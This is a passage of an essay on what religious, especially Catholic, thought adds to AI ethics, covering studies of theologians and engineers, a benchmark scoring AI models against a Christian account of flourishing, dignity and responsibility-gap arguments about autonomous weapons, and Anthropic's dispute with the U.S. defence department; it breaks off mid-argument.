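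If religious ideas were only general ethics in unfamiliar words, people without religious training should apply them much as theologians do. Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Bringing Religious Values Into Design*. They interviewed eight theologians who specialised in Catholic social teaching and eight software engineers who had little or no knowledge of it and no strong religious affiliation.

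Each participant received a handout explaining six principles, including human dignity, solidarity and care for creation, and short descriptions of twelve designs, seven for social media and five for the language models behind chatbots. One limited notifications to essential ones, and another concerned chatbots that don't imitate human beings. For each principle, the interviewer asked which designs the participant would choose to serve it, and why. Earlier researchers had written the designs with Catholic principles in mind, but the participants didn't know which design went with which principle.

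The theologians and engineers mostly agreed. Across the 72 possible pairings of a design with a principle, the number of people choosing a pairing never differed between the groups by more than five. When the gap was three or more, more theologians than engineers had chosen the pairing. For example, all eight theologians thought that recommendation algorithms users can understand and adjust serve human dignity, but only three engineers did. Seven theologians and two engineers connected consistent performance across languages with solidarity.

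Participants' reasons followed a similar pattern. The engineers rarely contradicted the theologians, but they relied mostly on ideas from the handout. When participants discussed dignity and social media, six theologians and only one engineer mentioned protecting the user's agency, meaning control over what one sees and does. This difference is weak evidence that theological training adds something, because agency is hardly a religious idea and six engineers also mentioned it when the same people discussed dignity and chatbots.

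The theologians may also have chosen more designs because of their profession. Conwill and colleagues mistakenly recruited a historian of Catholic social teaching, who understood the principles much as the theologians did but chose no designs for almost every principle. She explained that historians try to keep to a text's original meaning, while theologians are used to applying it to new cases. One engineer explained choosing few designs by saying that a team trying to follow too many would do the work badly.

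Some of the larger differences may be due to chance, since the study had eight people in each group and made 72 comparisons. The researchers urge caution about these differences and note that Catholic values may be unusually easy to translate into secular American ones. The results favour Habermas, because a short handout was often enough for unbelievers to apply a religious principle sensibly. The study would have needed a third group, such as secular ethicists, to test whether theology contributes anything beyond practice in moral reasoning.

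### AI models and a Christian account of flourishing

Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, found a larger difference. Several of them work for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. In December 2025 they put 807 questions to 20 leading AI models. The questions covered seven parts of life, including health, money, relationships and faith, and a little over half asked for judgement rather than facts.

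Other AI models then scored the answers from 0 to 100 twice, once by a general standard of human flourishing designed to suit many worldviews, and once by a Christian standard based on beliefs that the main churches share. The average score was 78 by the general standard and 61 by the Christian one, and every model tested did worse by the Christian standard. The average fell from 79 to 48 on faith and from 82 to 61 on happiness, but only from 80 to 75 on health, presumably because Christians and secular doctors give similar advice about looking after the body.

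One question came from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model's answer was that forgiveness helps the person who forgives, and it suggested a journal and a therapist. The Christian answer was that people should forgive because God has forgiven them, and it recommended prayer and perhaps a pastor or counsellor. Both answers encouraged forgiveness and added that it need not mean reconciliation. But their reasons can lead to different behaviour, because if forgiveness is only good for the forgiver's health, someone who is comfortable with a grudge has no reason to give it up.

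This is decent evidence that Christian teaching is more than generic ethics, but the size of the drop in scores proves little. The judges were looking for a Christian way of framing life's problems, and nobody had asked the models for one. A strict Buddhist or Kantian standard might have lowered the scores just as much. Skytland and colleagues did not test whether the models would score higher if told to answer as Christians. They also left out highly polarising subjects, where Christian and secular conclusions are most likely to differ, so the benchmark mostly measures differences in reasons and emphasis.

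The company has not published all the questions and answers, so outsiders cannot easily check the scoring. Skytland and colleagues worry that secular answers from AI gradually teach users a secular outlook, but they tested single replies and did not follow any users. Neither they nor Conwill and colleagues can show that religious language makes anyone act differently. Both groups studied everyday technology and advice, so their work provides no direct evidence about autonomous weapons or loss of control.

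### Su on what the encyclical contributes

The legal scholar Anna Su's assessment of Leo's letter in *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* (2026) fits the middle view well. She says its main points about technology will sound familiar to anyone who follows AI ethics. Secular writers had already argued that technology is never neutral, that the public should take part in decisions, and that someone must be responsible at every stage of an AI system's life. The place of these points in a long tradition of Catholic social thought may be new to these readers.

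In Su's view, Leo contributes a moral dimension to public discussion and gives legitimacy to critics of the way companies develop AI. His words have influence because the Church answers to neither shareholders nor states. That legitimacy is not a premise, and it doesn't make a bad criticism good. But people may be more likely to listen to a worker who objects to exploitative data practices when the Pope has made the same objection.

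Su mainly objects that Leo leaves out too much about what it means to be human. She doesn't think praising human imperfection is enough, and she wants to know what love and autonomy mean now and how to protect them. She also thinks his contrast between Babel and Jerusalem assumes that people stay the same while they choose how to use their tools. Thomas Aquinas taught that people acquire virtues through repeated action, and Su infers that they can lose them through disuse. If AI makes decisions for people and changes how they grieve, they may get less practice in patience, courage and love. She gives no evidence that this is happening, but the worry is specific enough for psychologists to investigate.

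Su suggests adding a story from the prophet Isaiah to express it. A man burns part of a piece of wood for fuel, carves the rest into an idol, and does not see that this is absurd. She takes the story to be about losing the ability to recognise the truth. An atheist can use it to describe people who defer to a machine that other people built, although Isaiah was angry because the man prayed to the idol.

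## Does being killed by a machine violate dignity, and does the argument need God?

Many objections to autonomous weapons concern mistakes, such as hitting a school or firing at a soldier who is surrendering. Some critics make the stronger claim that such a weapon wrongs the person it kills even when it makes no mistake, as when it lawfully attacks an enemy soldier whom a human gunner would have killed with the same missile. If these critics are right, better engineering can't solve the problem. Their claim is also a good test of what religion adds, because it relies on dignity.

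Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, made the claim in a 2013 report to the United Nations, for which he monitored unlawful executions. He acknowledged that robots don't kill out of panic or revenge, and that they don't rape. They can also wait until someone shoots at them, where a frightened soldier might fire first. Supposing that they would obey the law of war and save lives overall, Heyns asked whether it would still be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill. He called this "an overriding consideration", because if it is wrong, nothing else can justify using the weapons.

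The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that nobody may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision about that life, however few errors a machine would make. The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in the UN weapons talks, has also consistently objected to taking life-and-death decisions away from human moral agents, according to *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a briefing from the American Catholic bishops (USCCB). In paragraph 198 of his encyclical, Pope Leo says that people may not entrust lethal decisions to artificial systems.

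The argument that these critics share goes roughly like this:

1. Every human being has dignity.
2. A soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill still has it. He has lost the legal protection of his life for the time being, but not his claim to treatment as a person.
3. An attack can therefore be lawful and accurate and still wrong him, if it denies that he is a person.
4. An attack treats him as a person only if a human being makes a considered decision about it.
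5. When an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody makes that decision. The people who programmed and activated it made theirs earlier, without knowing whom it would kill or in what circumstances.
6. The attack therefore wrongs him.
7. Saving lives can't justify wronging him in this way.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Lim (2019) points out in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that someone who merely asserts these weapons threaten dignity is assuming what needs proof. Defenders of step 4 have to explain what a human decision gives a person who will die either way.

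### Data, recognition and mercy

One explanation is that the weapon treats its victim as data. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, objects that it reduces people to "the 0's and 1's of the digital code", making one death indistinguishable from any other. He compares the weapon to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. Courts and human rights bodies have condemned such laws because no judge considers the individual case. Heyns also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down, relying partly on the dignity of the people on board.

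Another explanation is that nobody recognises the victim as a person. A machine doesn't understand what a life is or what it means to end one. Heyns writes that machines lack "morality and mortality". Leo writes that moral judgement involves "the recognition of the other as a person", which calculation cannot replace. This standard is demanding for humans too. Asaro says that whoever decides must have time to think, proper training and enough information, and that a badly trained operator who approves a stream of targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton.

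The remaining explanation concerns mercy. Heyns says that killing in war has so far required both that the law permit it and that a human being find it warranted. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. Heyns admits that most people under attack have no real chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity, but he argues that war has never completely excluded the hope of doing so, and that autonomous weapons would.

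These explanations differ because recognition and mercy can each occur without the other. A sniper who watches a man for an hour may fully recognise him as a person and still show him no mercy. A machine that fired only when someone fired at it would spare many people without recognising any of them as people.

### Whether dignity is the right word

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks that critics of autonomous weapons stretch the word "dignity" too far. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), he observes that the term is useful in international politics partly because it can be interpreted in many ways, so even bitter opponents can agree on it. That flexibility also makes it a poor tool for settling disputes.

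Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sets out Birnbacher's complaints about how people use the term "dignity". Birnbacher says that dignity belongs to individuals, so an insult to the human species doesn't violate it. He argues that dignity isn't another name for morality either, since every wrong act would then violate it. He also objects to people using the word only to express disgust.

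Birnbacher ties dignity to a short list of basic rights: to be free from severe humiliation, to have some freedom of action, to receive help in severe need, to have a minimum quality of life, and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends. When he applies the list to autonomous weapons, he worries less about soldiers, who know what war involves and may be able to opt out, than about civilians who live in dread of an unpredictable weapon they can't escape. Such dread could be bad enough to violate their dignity, much as torture does, but missiles and drones under human control can cause it too.

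Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield, reports a good reply to the complaint about the species. Each time an army lets a machine decide to kill, a particular person dies, and the critic can say that the army wrongs that person. Birnbacher's remark about soldiers is also doubtful, because a conscript often can't opt out. But his list raises a difficulty for Heyns. A missile that kills a man instantly and without warning doesn't humiliate or frighten him, so Heyns has to say that someone can violate a man's dignity without his experiencing it. That could be true, since people can wrong a man by despising him behind his back, but it is harder to establish than a wrong that he feels.

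On one account of dignity, being killed by a machine would be an insult in itself. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes modern dignity as a noble rank that societies now extend to everyone. Ariadna Pop, in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), suggests that someone who accepts this could object to being killed by something of lower rank. She notes that opponents of autonomous weapons don't argue this way. They are probably right not to, since a landslide ranks even lower than a machine, and being killed by one is not an insult.

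The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker distrusts the concept of dignity because its history is short. His article *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) relies on the historian of ideas Remy Debes, who finds that English speakers hardly used "dignity" to mean the unearned worth of every human being before 1850. Baker adds that China's written submissions to the UN talks contained nearly all the standard objections to autonomous weapons, but not this one. His evidence suggests that the word may not persuade everyone, but it doesn't show that the idea is new, because the teaching that all people bear God's image is far older than 1850.

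### Artillery, bombers and landmines

Baker also says that nobody has explained convincingly how autonomous weapons violate dignity in a way that other weapons don't. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives examples of ordinary weapons that seem just as bad. An artillery crew firing at an enemy position may kill a soldier simply because he was standing there, without anyone on their side considering him as an individual. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on coordinates they had been given, and never saw the people below. Leveringhaus doubts that the pilots were thinking mainly about the value of human life. If their attacks didn't violate the dignity of enemy soldiers, it is hard to see why a machine's attack would.

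He also questions the claim that a machine decides who dies. A person decides to send the weapon against enemy soldiers, and the machine only determines which of them it hits. Who gets hit in war has always been partly a matter of luck.

Landmines are the easiest of these cases for the critics, who can condemn mines too. Asaro accepts that mines are forerunners of autonomous weapons. Heyns says in his UN report that states banned mines partly because a thing without morality or mortality shouldn't have power over life and death. Artillery and bombing are harder for the critics, unless they are willing to condemn most of modern war. Leveringhaus thinks that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them does.

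The critics can reply that the gunner at least knows there is an enemy position in front of him at that moment, while the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will find. This difference is real, but it is only one of degree, and it doesn't give the dead soldier any more individual attention. The objection therefore seriously weakens the complaint about data, since a gunner with a set of coordinates has little else to go on. It weakens the complaint about recognition nearly as much.

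The objection about mercy is stronger, because a pilot at 15,000 feet still has to press the button and can refuse. Leveringhaus himself defends an argument of this kind, the Argument from Human Agency, which holds that nobody can change the decision to kill once an autonomous weapon has selected its victim. He concedes that some human operators have almost no time to intervene, and concludes that their weapons are more troubling than people usually think.

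But a soldier who has the discretion to spare a prisoner can also murder one. Heyns's UN report mentions both "grace and compassion" and the human capacity for depravity. Anyone who wants to keep compassion on the battlefield has to accept some depravity too.

Baker's favourite objection is that the violation would often be invisible. He expects armies to prefer aircraft that can switch between autonomous flight and remote control. A family might then know that a missile had killed their son but never learn whether a machine had selected him. Baker grants that a secret wrong is still a wrong, as when a peeping Tom is never caught, but he thinks it an "uncomfortably ethereal" basis for the laws of war, which mostly aim to reduce physical suffering and work best when they are practical. Switchable aircraft are a serious problem for inspectors, but they would be just as serious a problem for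 a ban that aimed to protect civilians from errors, so they aren't a reason to drop the dignity argument in particular.

### Whether campaigners have better arguments

Sharkey supports a ban and agrees that autonomous weapons compromise human dignity, but she doubts that they are unique in doing so and thinks campaigners have stronger arguments. She is most convinced by the argument that machines can't reliably tell civilians from combatants because they don't understand social situations. A person can see that insurgents are burying their dead, or that someone has forced a child to carry a rifle. She also cites the need for human judgement in applying the law, and the danger that leaders will start wars more readily when none of their own soldiers will die. She accepts that dignity works as a rallying cry, but she wouldn't base the case for a ban on it.

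Rosert and Sauer give the best reply in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. If campaigners say the weapons are unlawful because they can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, they imply that the weapons become acceptable once they can. An argument from dignity would still apply. Sharkey wrote in 2018 that she saw no good reason to expect machines to gain the necessary understanding, but AI systems have since become much better at interpreting ambiguous situations. A campaigner who relies on her preferred argument now takes a greater risk.

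An argument that never goes out of date can still be unsound. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that the case for calling autonomous weapons "evil in themselves" is weaker than some critics say, but still strong enough to justify prohibiting them.

### Two strikes on the same target

Suppose an army wants to destroy a rocket launcher hidden in a town. It can send a crewed aircraft, or an autonomous one that will search the town, select the launcher and fire. Either attack would be lawful and would kill the four soldiers operating the launcher and ten civilians nearby.

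Under the dignity argument, the army should send the crew. No extra civilian dies, though the crew take a risk they would avoid if the army used a machine. A remotely piloted aircraft would remove most of that risk. It is less clear what the victims gain. If an officer radios the launcher's coordinates to the crew and they fire without looking, they treat the people below as data about as much as the machine would. If they look and think, they may recognise those people as persons, which would be a gain for the victims.

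Mercy is harder to assess here. Crews who sometimes see children and turn back will kill fewer civilians on average, and the figure of ten already includes this effect. If the machine still kills no more than the crews do, the crews must make errors that it avoids, and their mercy offsets those errors. Someone might value the chance of mercy for its own sake, but when the deaths are equal, that is a fairly modest reason for choosing the crew.

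The argument also applies awkwardly to the civilians. Leveringhaus describes a Kantian reading of double effect, the doctrine that people may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm they may not cause on purpose. On this reading, neither aircraft uses the civilians merely as a means, because the attack would have worked just as well if they had been elsewhere. Heyns, by contrast, thinks a machine reduces bystanders to objects even more clearly than it does soldiers.

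Suppose the machine would kill five civilians where the crew would kill ten. If dignity overrides other considerations, the army must still send the crew, even though five more people will die.

If the machine's five victims are among the ten whom the crew would kill, those five die either way. Sending the crew gives them whatever value there is in having a person decide their deaths, but it also kills five others. Those others have dignity too, and it would be hard to explain to them that they must die so that a person, not a machine, decides their neighbours' deaths. Before the attack, when no one in the town knows where the missile will land, most residents would presumably choose the aircraft that halves their risk.

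Heyns knows that a ban might cost lives. He answers that human rights don't always favour the safest option. People who oppose torture go on opposing it when it might save lives, and people who value privacy reject some surveillance that would prevent terrorist attacks. He says that what deserves protection is a dignified life, not mere biological survival. (By 2017 he was also describing the decision as a judgement about all the costs and benefits, which is milder than calling one consideration overriding.)

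The comparison with torture is weak here because a torturer does something terrible to a person who would otherwise have escaped it, while the machine's victims would have died anyway. The German airliner is a closer match, since its passengers were probably about to die too. But the German government could refuse to kill them, whereas this army is going to kill civilians whichever aircraft it sends. If five or ten deaths are too many for one rocket launcher, the army should call off the attack, for reasons that don't depend on a theory about machines.

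Asaro's more practical answer is that if a machine is better than people at sparing civilians, the army can use it to advise the crew and leave the decision to them. Where this works, the army saves the five lives and a person still decides. But sometimes the machine's advantage is its speed, or the enemy has jammed the radio link, and then a person who had to approve the attack would either lose the advantage or approve it without thinking.

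Heyns makes an exception that further reduces the harm a ban would do. He imagines a weapon that enters a building and kills a particular commander but none of the civilians inside. If a person has identified the commander and the weapon strikes soon afterwards, he thinks people may still have enough control. By the same reasoning, he might allow a machine to attack the launcher once an officer had found it. But he worries that armies would abuse a weapon with legitimate uses, as they did with landmines, and he thinks a general ban might be justified even if it leads to deaths in a few cases. He may be right, but this is an argument about consequences, so evidence about how armies behave could overturn it.

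Leveringhaus's argument fits the second strike best. He holds that losing human agency is a real loss, which only large humanitarian gains can justify. He doesn't say how large, but halving the number of dead civilians seems large enough. Under Step 7, which rules out any such trade-off, the people in the town would have to sacrifice too much.

### The argument without God

Steps 2 to 7 don't mention God. Only step 1 needs a foundation, and for a Catholic that foundation is the belief that humans are made in the image of God. We can test whether the argument needs this belief by replacing it with a secular premise and checking whether any later step fails.

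The complaint about data does not depend on God. On Kant's account of dignity, an attacker may not treat people as interchangeable units. Heyns makes the same point without theology, drawing on Ronald Dworkin's principle that everyone is entitled to "equal concern and respect" and on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which recognises a right to dignity. A premise about relationships also works. Chengeta, in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, bases the objection on ubuntu, a southern African idea that Heyns glosses as "I am because we are". This premise covers a baby who lives near the launcher, whom Kant's account has trouble including because it grounds dignity in rational agency.

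Recognition fits a relational premise even better, because it happens between people. Heyns cites the atheist philosopher Thomas Nagel for the view that force in war must remain a relation between persons. A Kantian can object that a machine cannot respect anyone.

This Kantian objection holds only while machines can't understand and respect persons. If engineers built one that could, the Kantian would have no further complaint about recognition, but a theologian might. The American bishops quote Psalm 115, in which God gives the earth "to the children of Adam". If authority over human life comes from God, and he has entrusted it only to human beings, they can't pass it on even to a machine like this. Asaro makes a similar argument without God, that a commander may hand the decision only to another responsible human agent. But part of his reason is that machines aren't responsible, which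 would not apply to a machine that understood and respected persons. Edward Harcourt's special tie among human beings could support a rule that holds however good machines become, but only for as long as people kept machines outside that tie.

The sanctity of life, the belief that human life is sacred because it belongs to God, does not by itself support a special objection to killing by machines. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes Leo's demand that the use of AI in war respect "human dignity and the sanctity of life". But the sanctity of life counts against killing by anyone, and against ten deaths more than against five. Without the further premise about who may kill, it favours the machine in the second strike.

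The secular premises fall short on mercy because they don't show that a soldier is owed it. Leveringhaus says that pity and mercy are good reasons not to kill a man who has no right to be spared, and he doesn't need an account of dignity to say so. But if the man has no claim to mercy, a weapon that can't show it removes something valuable from war without wronging him, and step 6 fails. Kant's duty to help others leaves people much freedom about whom to help and when. Cora Diamond's idea of the fellow creature explains why George Orwell spared a soldier in Spain, but it doesn't show that Orwell owed him that.

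Jesus's command to love one's enemies gives Christians a premise that would fill the gap. If mercy is a duty, a state that fights with weapons incapable of mercy has arranged in advance to neglect that duty. But a duty to God isn't automatically a claim that the enemy soldier can make, and Wolterstorff's account of God's attachment to human beings has the same difficulty. Most Christian teaching on war has also allowed soldiers to kill lawful targets. A Christian commander who took the command seriously would have to consider the five civilians whom the crew would kill and the machine would not, as well as the four men with the launcher. That gives him a reason to send the machine, and perhaps a better one to leave the launcher alone, if his own side can tolerate the rocket fire.

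## Can responsibility for killing be handed to a machine?

A court can ask a soldier who kills the wrong people what he knew and why he fired, but when an autonomous weapon kills them, everyone involved may have a decent excuse. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be blamed. This objection to autonomous weapons differs from the one about the victim's dignity because it concerns the people who should answer for the death.

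The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He began with the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. If a lift falls because the manufacturer chose a weak cable, the manufacturer is to blame, and if it falls because the owner overloaded it, the owner is. But some programs keep learning after they leave the factory, so neither the maker nor the owner can predict what they will do. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

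Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have already laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, so Sparrow looks for someone to take the pilot's place:

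1. People can fight a war justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths they cause.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the aircraft might choose the wrong targets. They built it to make choices they could not foresee, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up child does.
3. The commander is not responsible, because he did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice.
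4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to send such a weapon to war.

Sparrow's argument by elimination fails because it excuses the commander too easily. He recognizes that officers already answer for shells that go astray, but replies that a shell doesn't choose anything, and that the more a weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it. Yet a commander who releases a weapon knowing that he can't predict it is responsible for that decision, just as a man who lets a fighting dog loose in a playground is responsible when it attacks a child.

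The gap is harder to deny when a weapon kills the wrong people even though the commander had good grounds for trusting it, such as thousands of successful trials in similar terrain. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that nobody need be to blame in such a case, and that this isn't always unjust. If a bridge built to a standard that society considers safe enough collapses in a freak storm, people grieve without looking for a culprit. The comparison helps, but people who drive over a bridge benefit from it and have some say in how safe it must be, whereas villagers under an enemy's drone don't benefit from it and have no say in its safety.

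### Leo's prohibition and Arkin's robots

In paragraphs 197–200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo addresses the responsibility gap by forbidding people to create it. The USCCB briefing quotes his reasoning from paragraph 198 that "moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation" because it involves conscience and personal responsibility. He concludes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, and the surrounding paragraphs set out criteria and requirements for using AI in war. The word "irreversible" extends the rule beyond weapons, and it seems to cover a hospital program that can switch off a ventilator.

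Responsibility supports this inference better than calculation does. A machine that did more than calculate would escape a rule based only on calculation. But if somebody must answer for the death, even a machine that always reached the right verdict shouldn't be put in charge, because it can't stand trial or repent. In the same paragraph, Leo allows that people can build sound values into AI, so he isn't claiming that all such weapons are equally bad. A weapon that spares the wounded is still better than one that doesn't.

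The American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known opposing case, which starts from how soldiers behave. In a 2006 army survey of American troops in Iraq, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Arkin thinks robots could do better, partly because they feel no panic or anger and can hold their fire, as Heyns also acknowledges. He adds that a robot need not ignore evidence that contradicts its predictions.

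In a 2009 book, Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that checks every attack a robot proposes. It blocks any attack that the laws of war forbid or that the robot's orders don't require. He added a "responsibility advisor", which shows officers before a mission what they will be answerable for and prevents the launch until they explicitly accept that responsibility. Arkin asks only that robots do better than soldiers, and he has supported a moratorium on using them until someone shows that they can.

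His case is serious because a rule that keeps human beings in charge also lets their fear and rage affect decisions to kill. But Leo, in his remark about calculation, identifies the governor's hardest task. The law forbids attacks that would kill too many civilians for the military advantage they bring, and there is no common unit for comparing six dead villagers with a destroyed radar.

Armies do use numerical thresholds in decisions about killing civilians. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than thirty civilians. The threshold determined which strikes he reviewed, but he decided whether they went ahead. According to press reports at the time, commanders proposed more than fifty such strikes and he approved them all, so requiring his approval did not obviously save anyone.

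The responsibility advisor doesn't solve Matthias's problem. An officer can sign for whatever the weapon does, and a court can use his signature to identify whom to pursue, but signing doesn't help him predict what the weapon will do. Similarly, a navy may remove a captain from command over a collision that happened while he slept. This probably makes captains careful, but it doesn't show that a particular captain did anything wrong.

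### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theologians have spent centuries thinking about people who help others do wrong. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that a servant commits no mortal sin if, for fear of losing his job, he lends his shoulders to a master climbing through a window to violate a virgin. Later theologians, especially Alphonsus Liguori in the eighteenth century, defined more precisely when such help is wrong.

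Formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose, is always wrong. Material cooperation, in which he contributes without sharing that purpose, can be permissible if his own act isn't wrong in itself and he has a good enough reason for it. He needs a better reason if the wrong is grave, if the wrongdoer couldn't manage without him, or if his help is close to the deed. Driving burglars to the house is what theologians call proximate cooperation, while selling them petrol that morning is remote.

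Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone into a valley to find and destroy trucks carrying rockets. The drone attacks a truck full of irrigation pipes and kills six farmers. A designer wrote the software that recognises targets, and her company sold the drone. A commander chose the valley. An operator launched the drone and could have called it back.

None of them wanted to kill farmers, so none cooperated formally in killing them. The designer's part was remote, since she may have done it years earlier without knowing where the drone would fly. But if she noticed that the test pictures included no farm vehicles and kept quiet, she did wrong herself, regardless of any theory of cooperation. The company's part was less remote because it knew the buyer and the purpose. It may also have divided the relevant knowledge among so many employees that none knew enough to object.

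The commander's part was proximate, and his guilt depends largely on what he could have found out, for example that farmers use the road at harvest time. The operator was closest, but he may have had twenty seconds of blurred video to decide whether to overrule a system his superiors had told him to trust. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in his position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Moral theologians would agree that ignorance and pressure reduce his guilt, so the person closest to the killing is not necessarily the most to blame.

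This is a sensible way to discuss the four, but cooperation requires a wrongdoer. The servant was helping his master, but nobody can be a drone's accomplice, because in Catholic teaching a drone isn't a moral agent. If none of the four has done anything wrong, there is no wrong for the others to have helped with.

If Leo is right that nobody may entrust lethal decisions to a machine, the commander did wrong when he sent the drone, and the other three helped him. The company's position also looks worse. It may have regretted every civilian death, but it built the drone so that a machine would decide whom to kill. It shared that purpose with the army, so its cooperation was formal. On this view there is no responsibility gap, because people are to blame for handing over the decision.

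But the commander is to blame for sending the drone, so he would be just as guilty if it had hit a truck full of rockets. The farmers' deaths add to his guilt only if he was also careless, which their families would probably find a strange account of what he had done to them. Anyone who rejects the prohibition, as Arkin does, still has to explain who answers for the deaths when all four people were careful. Without the prohibition, the distinctions only sort degrees of blame among people who are already at fault.

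Secular ethicists can do that sorting too. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin consider how bad the main wrong is, how much the helper contributes to it, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Their criteria overlap heavily with Liguori's. The Catholic version has the advantage that confessors have tested it on a great many cases, but an atheist could use it without changing much.

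### The archers at Hastings

A few years after the Norman victory at Hastings in 1066, the bishops of Normandy imposed penances, confirmed by a papal legate, on the men who had fought there. The Pope had reportedly supported the invasion, so the penances weren't for joining the wrong side. A soldier had to do a year of penance for each man he knew he had killed, and forty days if he had struck a man without knowing whether he died. A soldier who had lost count of the men he killed had to do penance one day a week for life, unless he built or endowed a church.

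The bishops made a separate rule for archers, who couldn't know how many people they had killed or wounded. Each archer owed three Lents of penance, or three periods of forty days.

A commander who sends an autonomous weapon is in something like the archer's position, because he releases it towards other people and may never learn exactly what it did. The bishops gave each archer a definite task that acknowledged the dead and eventually ended, without trying to work out his share of the deaths or treating his ignorance as an acquittal.

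Churchmen of the period often required penance for killing in battle, even on a ruler's orders, but this does not mean they had a modern theory of guilt without fault. They may have assumed that most soldiers had killed with some anger or greed. Allowing people to build a church as penance is also an awkward precedent. William the Conqueror is said to have founded Battle Abbey to atone for the bloodshed at Hastings. An arms company might gladly endow a chapel if that discharged its responsibility for killing.

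Secular writers have noticed the same kind of guilt. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels a regret that a bystander doesn't, which Williams called agent-regret, and people would think less of him if he didn't feel it. Psychologists study a more damaging form of it in soldiers. In 2009 Brett Litz and colleagues described moral injury as the lasting harm that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. They proposed a treatment that closely resembles confession, but without a priest. The patient holds an imaginary conversation with a kindly moral authority and later makes amends.

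Unlike therapy, which treats people who are suffering, the bishops' penance applied to everyone who had fought. A commander who felt no distress after the six farmers died would have no moral injury to treat, but he would still have owed the bishops three Lents of penance. An army could copy this without theology, for instance by requiring officers to meet the families of people their weapons killed by mistake. Few armies do anything like it, so the Church at least has a model to offer. But penance can't give the farmers' families someone to blame, and it means little to an officer who doesn't recognise the bishop's authority.

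### Anthropic's two refusals

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had to decide what a supplier may refuse to sell. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

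In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. The limits were only contractual promises, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or prevent a forbidden use.

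On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. The formal designation followed in early March.

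Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and said that such decisions don't belong to "unelected tech executives". A reader of Leo's encyclical should take this complaint seriously, because Leo also objects when a few people in a company choose values for everyone else. But declining a sale gave Anthropic only limited power, since Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors.

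### The Catholic scholars' brief

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A week later, fourteen scholars filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. They called themselves the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) and wrote in their own names, not for the Church. Charles Camosy, Joseph Vukov, Brian Boyd and Brian Patrick Green drafted the moral argument. The scholars disagreed about what good AI might do and said they did not favor Anthropic in general, but they thought Catholic teaching supported both of its refusals.

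Their main argument against autonomous weapons comes from *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory about conduct in war:

1. An act of war is permissible only if its force is proportionate to a legitimate military goal and it respects the immunity of noncombatants.
2. A human being must make a particular judgement that the act meets each of these conditions.
3. Such judgements require prudence, or practical wisdom, and are "not mere pattern matching".
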